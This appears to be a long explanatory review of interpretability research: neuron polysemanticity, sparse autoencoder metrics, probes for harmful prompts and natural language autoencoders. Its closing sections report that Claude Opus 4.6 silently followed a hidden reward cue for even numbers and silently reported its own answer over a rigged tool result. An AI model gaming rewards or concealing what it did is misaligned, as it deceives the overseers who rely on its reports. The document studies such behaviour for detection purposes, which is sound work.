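Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the AI company Goodfire, was among the first to argue for superposition. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that these early advocates misread the evidence. It returns to a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seems to spread its signal over neurons for dogs. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

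Cammarata also offers a different explanation for the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neurons made sense. Cammarata attributes this to design flaws that overloaded the network's later layers, and to weak tools that made those layers look less interpretable than they were. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, with improvements that have since become standard, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The smaller ones had broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several. They did not have the combinations of unrelated things that superposition would predict for a network short of room.

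For language models, Cammarata's figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, another open model from Alibaba. They count neuron poles instead of neurons. In most recent models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the stream's vector x:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input for strongly positive ones. The first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of the second factor determines whether the neuron adds its output vector or the negative of it. These two signs are the neuron's poles, and they can have different roles.

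Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures are far better than those from 2023, but the models, tools and criteria have all changed, so the difference doesn't measure progress on any single test.

According to Cammarata, most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron first learns to detect something narrow, then something related to it, and then something related to that. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might well conclude that it detected two unrelated things.

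The dispute is therefore about why things share a neuron. Under superposition, they share one because they rarely occur together and so don't interfere, whatever their meanings. Under recursive generalization, they share one because one developed from the other. Telling these explanations apart requires deciding what counts as related, and an inventive reader can find a link between most pairs of things. Cammarata now holds that a neuron for cats and cars in InceptionV1 was responding to a V shape that both have. That may be right, but a common shape is easy to suggest after the fact. Watching a neuron start responding to one thing after another during training, as Cammarata did with "diy", provides better evidence.

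### Tests of the neurons' effects

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026). The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons matter at a time by setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at every step. The model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. But Tigges and colleagues say some neurons are polysemantic, such as one that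 responds mainly to Colorado and, in rare cases, to tornadoes.

They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested what the descriptions could predict. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random text is unrelated to any given neuron. In a harder test, they ablated the neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description alone. This undid 73% of the damage from ablation that such a replacement could have undone. The agents could also write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

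The research lab Transluce automatically generated descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The descriptions scored 0.61 on average on Transluce's own quality measure, slightly better than the 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a sample of the neurons. Transluce later showed, in November 2025, that circuits made of neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits made of SAE features.

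Descriptions like Transluce's cover what makes a neuron active. In work from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026) argue that researchers should also look at the effect of the neuron's output. One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. Transluce's description of the neuron doesn't mention the name.

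Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the stream at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were more spread out, so making the model get one wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

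Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read what a neuron writes. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, here recording how small changes at one layer affect what the model computes later. Averaging these tables over many positions gives one fixed matrix per layer that translates a vector into the concepts it stands for. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy derivatives from some positions corrupt the average, and they offer a version that mostly discards them. A neuron's output vector is therefore exact, but interpreting it relies on an imperfect tool, much as labelling an SAE's features does.

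### Objections to the case for neurons

Cammarata's percentages depend heavily on which activations the auditor counts and how broadly the auditor defines a single function. One neuron in Qwen3-32B responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one function if the auditor ignores the weak activations or treats "ships and the technology of the age" as one thing, and several otherwise. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises readers to treat the percentages as a rough guide. When Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

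The 92.2% figure also depends on the researchers' choices. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues tested one model and left out its "shared expert", a part of each layer that processes every token. With those neurons included, the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. inneratom-ai then measured the share of neurons that 23 open models need for each token to keep the increase in loss to 2.9% or less. In four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000, while the largest needs 21.5%, or about 286,000.

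For someone trying to read a model, the number of neurons matters more than their share of the total. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons per token come to about 4,600 per layer. An SAE typically has fifty or a hundred active entries, although using so few would probably damage the model's predictions more than using the neurons would. Still, a person would find it very hard to read 286,000 descriptions for a single token, even if each were clear and correct.

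inneratom-ai also suspects that mixture-of-experts models make neurons look cleaner than they are. The router sends similar tokens to the same expert, so the neurons there only ever see a narrow range of text. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The Goodfire model may be different, since its router depends much less on what the token is, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on it. Nor has inneratom-ai finished testing the claim about 90% of poles.

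Another objection concerns the choice of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up reverse engineering partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and argues that success on ordinary text is weak evidence that they can do so. The post proposes trying the neuron descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, odd tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests that an explanation should help us predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. Shone and Dunlap note that a 2021 study had already found that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

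The residual stream may have superposition even if the MLP neurons don't. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but thinks that having it in the neurons as well would create too much interference. The dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B support the claim about the stream. By the end of the model, 458,752 neurons can have written to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. Their output vectors can't all be at right angles, so a later layer that reads one of them will usually pick up a little of many others.

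If Linsefors is right, neurons and SAEs describe partly different things. Neurons show what each MLP added to the state but not what attention added, and dividing the full sum at a given layer still requires another method. An SAE divides that sum directly, whichever components contributed to it, but the parts it produces are a guess.

The broadest complaint is that readable neurons have not yet explained much complex behaviour. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises reactions to Cammarata's essay that MIT Technology Review gathered. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall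 picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Jonas and Kording's analyses of a microchip show why that last question is important. Any engineer can describe a single transistor, but the analyses still did not reveal how the chip works. Similarly, researchers could have a clear label for every neuron in a model and still not understand how the model works.

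Some early evidence suggests that neurons are useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they write, without further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in the fine-tuned model.

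## How much does a partial reconstruction capture, and does the missing part matter?

Even in a network with only two neurons, a reconstruction can score well but lose what the network needs to produce its answer, or score badly but keep everything the answer depends on.

### A network that computes exclusive-or

Exclusive-or gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. For inputs a and b, the following network computes it:

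h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The neuron h₁ counts the inputs that are 1, and h₂ is active only when both inputs are 1. The output is h₁ minus twice h₂, which reduces a count of 2 to 0. If the four possible inputs are equally likely, the average state is (1, 0.25). The average squared distance from this state is 0.5 for h₁ and 0.1875 for h₂, or 0.6875 in total.

Suppose a researcher keeps h₁ and replaces h₂ with its average. The only error is then in h₂, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.5/0.6875, or about 73%, which is in the range natural language autoencoders reach. But the output becomes h₁ − 0.5, which is highest for (1, 1), an input that should give 0.

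Now suppose the researcher keeps only the component of the state along the direction (1, −2) and sets the rest to its average. That component accounts for 0.05 of the total variance of 0.6875, so the FVE is about 7%. But the output depends only on that component, so all four answers are exactly right.

| Input | State (h₁, h₂) | Correct output | Output from h₁ alone (FVE 73%) | Output from the (1, −2) component (FVE 7%) |
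|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The FVE weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, but a direction's effect on behaviour depends on how the rest of the network uses it. In this example, the formula for y shows which direction matters. In a language model, dozens of nonlinear layers may lie between the activations and the output, so researchers usually have to measure the effect by experiment.

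### From squared error to lost training compute

The standard experiment is to replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions and run the remaining layers as usual. The model's predictions get worse, and the increase in next-token loss measures how much. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and a rise of 0.1 nats means that the geometric mean of the correct tokens' probabilities falls by about 10%.

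Many papers convert the rise into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the loss of the untouched model, H* is the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and H₀ is the loss when every activation at that layer is set to zero. H₀ is a weak baseline because setting the whole residual stream to zero removes everything the model has computed so far, which makes almost any reconstruction look good by comparison.

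A model that guessed evenly among the 128,256 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.8. In a hypothetical case where zeroing raises the loss from 2.0 to that level and the reconstruction raises it to 2.5, the loss recovered is 95%. But with the reconstruction, the model gives the correct token only about 61% of the probability it originally gave.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed a more demanding measure, which is how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. They trained an SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations. Its loss recovered was 98.2%, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The two figures differ so much because a language model's loss falls quickly early in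 training and then ever more slowly, so the last small improvements take most of the compute.

Later in 2024 the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq estimated that most SAEs did worse than this, reducing a model's performance to that of one trained with 1 to 10% of the compute or less. The estimate was rough, because it relied on extrapolated scaling curves and Bushnaq found most published scores hard to convert. It also covered only one SAE at one layer. Following a computation through the network requires SAEs at several layers, and their errors can add up.

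The 10% compute figure doesn't mean that the SAE captured 10% of what GPT-4 knows or does. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would still be good at most things, and would probably make different mistakes from a large model with a damaged layer. The figure is useful mainly for correcting the impression given by loss-recovered percentages in the high nineties. Such percentages are still common. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, reports loss recovered against the zeroed baseline.

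### When one direction supplies most of the score

The FVE can also overstate how much a reconstruction captures when most of the variance lies along a single direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that one direction accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied. The cause is massive activations, enormous values that early layers write at a few token positions. Models use them to create "attention sinks", positions that attract attention from other tokens, and the values can be much the same whatever the text is about.

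An SAE reproduces this one direction almost perfectly, so it can explain nearly all of the variance even if it captures little else. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all the other directions unexplained. Those other directions account for only about 0.11% of the total, so missing a third of their variance lowers the overall figure by less than 0.04 percentage points.

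Leaving the dominant direction out of a reconstruction would damage the model's behaviour. But the direction carries little information about the text, which is what someone reading the features wants to know about. Delisle and Tan therefore subtract it before training the SAE and add it back exactly afterwards. This reduced the error in the other directions by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

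How much this affects published scores depends on how each team prepared its activations. In Gemma Scope 2, the typical unexplained share is about twice as large once the dominant direction is left out. In the original Gemma Scope and in OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, it hardly changes. The OpenAI team had rescaled each activation first, and without that step the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is about eleven times the reported one. FVE scores are therefore comparable only if the activations were scaled in the same way. Even outside the dominant direction, Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs explained between 67 and 88% of the variance with 64 active entries.

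### What the missing part consists of

Larger dictionaries may never capture all of the missing part. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to reconstruction error at different dictionary sizes, and the fit was much better when they assumed that some error would remain however large the dictionary became.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this error in public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted linear functions to predict the error vector h − ĥ from the activation h. These predicted about half of the error vector, although the share ranged from 15 to 72% across SAEs. A linear function of h could also often predict more than 90% of the variation in the error's size.

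So SAE error is far from random. The half that can be predicted linearly from the original activation suggests that an SAE misses whole groups of directions, some of which a larger SAE could learn. This half still doesn't count as recovered, because predicting it requires the complete activation, which the short list of features was supposed to replace.

The nonlinear half of the error is more worrying because, at the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew with the number of active entries held fixed. If that pattern continues, adding entries will never remove it. The larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as the smaller ones. Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear half contains few features of the kind an SAE can learn. When they trained new SAEs on each half, the one trained on the nonlinear half left 59% of the variance unexplained, against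 54% for the other, and its entries were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are small, but the nonlinear error's constancy across dictionary sizes also supports treating the two halves as different kinds of error.

Curved features may be one source of the reconstruction error. If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, no single direction stands for the day. An SAE can only cover the circle by adding more and more entries, each for a short arc. Each addition lowers the error a little without showing that the points form a circle.

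To test whether the model uses the missing part, Engels and colleagues added each of the error's two parts back to the reconstruction and measured the loss again. Each part improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the model evidently uses both. They also cite work in which SAE errors harmed predictions no more than changes pointing from one real activation towards another. An earlier comparison, with random changes of the same size, had found the errors more harmful.

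The exclusive-or network shows that the score can be completely unrelated to behaviour, but these results show that the two are usually related on ordinary text. Gao and colleagues found a clean mathematical relation between squared error and the rise in loss for SAEs that differed only in size. The relation could fail when they changed the number of active entries after training. It also concerns an average over many tokens, so it gives little assurance about any particular behaviour, especially a rare one.

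### Dictionaries for a single subject

A general dictionary is most likely to miss rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, could list every London borough when asked, but researchers who trained an SAE with 34 million entries on the model found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, cite an estimate that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens might take a dictionary of a billion features. They instead trained a general SAE further on text about one subject, such as physics, which captured more of the subject's rare terms.

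In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text, using 195,000 exam questions and similar examples. At layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, these SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than the corresponding Gemma Scope SAEs and recovered more of the loss. Their features were also more useful. The medical SAEs had features for infectious mononucleosis and the heart's chambers, while many of the Gemma Scope features active on the same kind of text represented words such as "often" and "get".

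The remaining error was smaller and less linearly predictable, which is consistent with the SAEs having learned most of the directions they could. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a subject requires. This goes beyond their evidence, because part of the activation remained unexplained and nobody knows what it contributes to a medical answer. The approach also requires the researcher to know the subject in advance, so it suits a hospital checking a diagnostic model better than someone looking for behaviour that nobody has thought of.

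### Whether better scores mean better features

Even if a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructed every activation perfectly, its features could be wrong. In the extreme case, an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active entry at a time could do this by giving each activation its own entry, which would explain nothing. Practical SAEs are nowhere near this extreme, but they have a milder form of the same problem.

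*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, including whether single dictionary entries match known concepts and whether researchers can change one fact about a city without changing others. SAEs that reconstructed activations better did not reliably do better on the other measures. The clearest example was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features together in a hierarchy. It reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best alternatives but performed best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. For most other designs, larger dictionaries improved reconstruction but made it harder to isolate a concept.

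Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested these measures by rerunning them on the same SAE, trying them on artificial data and following SAEs through training. Two measures failed so badly that Chanin advises against using them, and most of the others were noisier than researchers had assumed. Both failed measures are among the five on which the Matryoshka SAE did best, so its advantage is less certain than it first appeared.

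Artificial data allow a more direct test, because the researcher chooses the features and so knows what the SAE should find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in such data but found only 7 to 9% of the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that one design improved its reconstruction by exploiting interference between overlapping features, without learning the features themselves. The benchmark's data obey the linear representation hypothesis by construction. Real activations may not, so success on the benchmark wouldn't prove much about language models, though failure is still a bad sign.

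### Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied whether SAEs help with a task people already want done. They chose the task of detecting prompts in which the user intends harm, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to ignore its safety training.

Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, with weights learned from labelled examples. They compared it with probes that used only one or a few SAE entries. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, since a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

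They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. The test included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

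The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single SAE entry could not fit the training data well. Probes that used about 20 entries fit it well and handled new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Another of their comparisons better shows what a reconstruction loses. They trained a linear probe on the complete SAE reconstruction, which gave it as many numbers to work with as the probe on the original activation. Its score was only 0.0018 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the SAEs trained on chat. The reconstruction therefore kept most of the information about harmful intent, and what it lost mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts, so a test on familiar prompts alone would hardly have detected the loss.

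SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. The entries that best separated the two classes included one for question marks, which showed the team that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team fixed the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study covering many datasets, found that simpler methods could also detect such flaws. Its SAE probes sometimes did best on a single dataset but brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. The DeepMind team, citing this and other disappointing results, made basic SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

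Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment did not really test SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, he argued, probes built on it might not generalise better, because the idea that classifiers generalise better when they rely on few concepts is a separate hypothesis. In his view, a fairer test would let people read the SAE's entries and decide which ones a classifier may use. They could then remove an unwanted cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, without labelled examples that separate the cue from the real signal.

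This is a good objection to the comparison with 20-entry probes, and Smith and colleagues had become unsure whether an ideal SAE should win it. But it doesn't explain why the probe trained on the complete reconstruction did worse, since that probe had no limit on how many concepts it used. Another reader suggested that the model's own concept may be close to "harmful intent" without matching the human labels. A linear probe will find whatever direction fits the labels, whereas an SAE might find the concept the model uses. If so, a better test would be to predict what the model does, such as whether it refuses. The DeepMind experiment can't settle this because its labels recorded what the user wanted, whether or not the model complied.

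The two sides agree more than the argument suggests. Marks was content to treat SAEs as a kind of clustering loosely linked to the model's mechanisms, and DeepMind's researchers still considered them useful for generating hypotheses. *Position* (2025) similarly recommends SAEs for discovering unknowns. Researchers who hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts have more reason to be disappointed.

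### What a partial reconstruction allows one to say

If an SAE entry for Texas is active on the Dallas prompt, and its label has held up in tests, a researcher can say that Texas is decodable from the state, even though part of the state remains unexplained. But because of that unexplained part, a missing entry doesn't show that the concept is missing. The SAE had no entries for about 40% of London's boroughs, though the model could name them all, and no single entry reliably detected harmful intent, though a linear probe on the same activations was almost perfect. An auditor who finds no entry for deception therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

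A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about a specific behaviour has to insert the reconstruction into the model and check that behaviour directly, because a small average rise in loss can hide a complete failure on a few prompts. If the model still answers "Austin", the reconstruction contains enough for that answer on that prompt. If the answer changes, something in the remainder mattered, though the researcher can't tell from this test what it was. Researchers who trace circuits often keep the remainder in their diagrams as "error nodes" so they can see when an answer depends on it.

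A reconstruction may preserve the answer and little else. In the exclusive-or network, the reconstruction with an FVE of 7% turns (0, 0) and (1, 1) into the same state, (0.9, 0.45). It always gives the right output, but nobody could learn from it that the network counts its inputs and then corrects the count when both are 1.

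## Can a state be put into words, and what does an accurate round trip prove?

Researchers can now turn the activation at one token position into a few short passages of English, and a second model can rebuild most of that activation from the English alone. An accurate round trip shows that the passages contain enough information to identify the activation, but it doesn't show that their claims are true, and many of them are false.

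### Reading an activation as a list of words

The simplest way to put an activation into words is to treat it as if the model had finished computing. A language model gets its next-token scores by multiplying its final vector by a fixed matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer:

scores = W_U h(l)

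The highest-scoring tokens serve as a rough description of the activation. The method needs no training, but it assumes that the middle layers represent words in the same directions as the last layer, an assumption that is often wrong.

Shone and Dunlap read what neurons write using the J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in a 2026 paper. It uses average derivatives to try to account for the layers in between. For a refined version, the J++ lens, Ayonrinde and Lindsey sort the activations at each layer into groups of similar ones, fit a separate table of derivatives to each group, and combine the tables with learned weights. The result is still one matrix per layer. In their tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did. On the Dallas prompt, the intermediate step would be "Texas".

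A lens can only produce a ranked list of tokens. If "Russian" and "user" both rank highly, the list doesn't show whether the user speaks Russian or asked about Russia.

### Asking a second model about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take an activation and answer questions about it in ordinary sentences. The researcher inserts the activation into the oracle's input, where a word's vector would normally go, and adds a question such as "What language is this text in?" Training requires questions with known answers, so one dataset uses conversations in which the model was following a known instruction, paired with questions about the behaviour that the instruction called for.

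The question itself can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simply rewording a question shifted their scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it invented an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

An oracle may also answer from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two related methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. In Patchscopes, a model reads the activations without extra training, while in LIT, researchers first train the reader on questions and answers. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both the model under study and the reader, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also averaged 64% when it saw only the input text. Success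 on these questions is therefore no evidence that a reader gets anything from the activations beyond what is in the text.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the model under study on biographies of invented people, so that it learned facts that the reader had not. Both methods scored 0% on all six attributes. In a reversed version, they trained only the reader on the biographies. The reader then answered correctly 12 to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the attribute, although the model under study had never learned the facts. Guessing explains some of this accuracy, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the reader could have learned those values only from its own training.

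Other readers have recovered information that was not in the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites work in which activation oracles recovered secrets that researchers had fine-tuned into a model and that appeared nowhere in the conversation. But a fluent answer does not show that a reader has recovered such information.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

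A natural language autoencoder (NLA) adds a test that oracles lack. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in text, and a second, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from that text. Text unrelated to the activation shouldn't help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who published the method in May 2026, make both models from copies of the model they want to study, which they call the target.

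The verbalizer is a complete copy. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace the placeholder's input vector with the activation, multiplied by a fixed number. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned matrix and offset turn its vector at the last position into the reconstruction ĥ. Training aims to minimise

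loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

with both vectors scaled to length one. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the score depends only on direction. A description loses nothing by leaving out how large the activation was.

Unmodified copies of the target are poor starting points because they have never been trained to take a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both models a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They train the verbalizer to produce Claude's answer from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from Claude's answer. This alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The verbalizer therefore learns its style, and initially what to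 mention, from Claude's guesses based on the text.

The two models then train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and the true activations as targets. The verbalizer can't learn this way, because its output is a series of separate word choices with no smooth path from the error back to its weights. It learns by reinforcement learning instead. For the open models, the method samples several descriptions of the same activation, gives each the reward

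reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

and makes the better ones more likely. A further penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have drifted from those it had after the warm start. This helps keep the descriptions in readable English. The reward alone would be just as high for gibberish that the reconstructor had learned to decode, and in some early runs without the warm start the text did become garbled while the FVE went on rising.

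*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports an FVE of 0.712 from an independent run of the published models on new text, within the 0.6 to 0.8 range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report. The FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes several times as much training as the last. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen high-end graphics processors. Each NLA covers a single layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the target model. Each description can take up to 500 tokens, so running the NLA on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

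Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions became more informative as the FVE rose, as measured by five tests with known answers, though some gains were small. The score on a classification test rose from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6, the largest of the three Claude models they studied. They note that a language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests therefore can't show that an NLA reveals anything more than the text does, and the factual questions that Li and colleagues criticised have the same limitation.

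### Editing a description to change what the model does

A stronger test changes the description and checks whether the target model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model typically completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned rabbits. This suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance, as earlier work had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

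To test this, they edited the description at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and the edited description through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two results:

Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

They then steered the model by adding this difference to the true activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

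Here α sets the strength of the change relative to the size of the activation. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other removes the errors they share, which matters when a reconstruction leaves a third of the variance unexplained.

With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked about half the time and produced some odd results, such as a line about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, didn't change Opus 4.6's behaviour. The replacement worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

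The rhyme experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that an edit containing the word "mouse" simply makes the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever the original state was doing. In a second experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its system prompt that indicated a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the NLA's descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at one token of the system prompt, and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked by promoting a word it contained.

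This is the best evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses, but the set-up is fragile. Small details of the prompt, such as the size of the reward in the code, changed how often the model answered with even numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that the original behaviour doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

### What NLAs turned up in safety testing

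Anthropic used NLAs while testing Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. In five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language early and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

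The pattern led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. They searched the data and found such pairs. The NLA's output had led them to a good guess, and the faulty data confirmed it independently.

In another test, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and was relying on that answer. Attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to an output, supported this account. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

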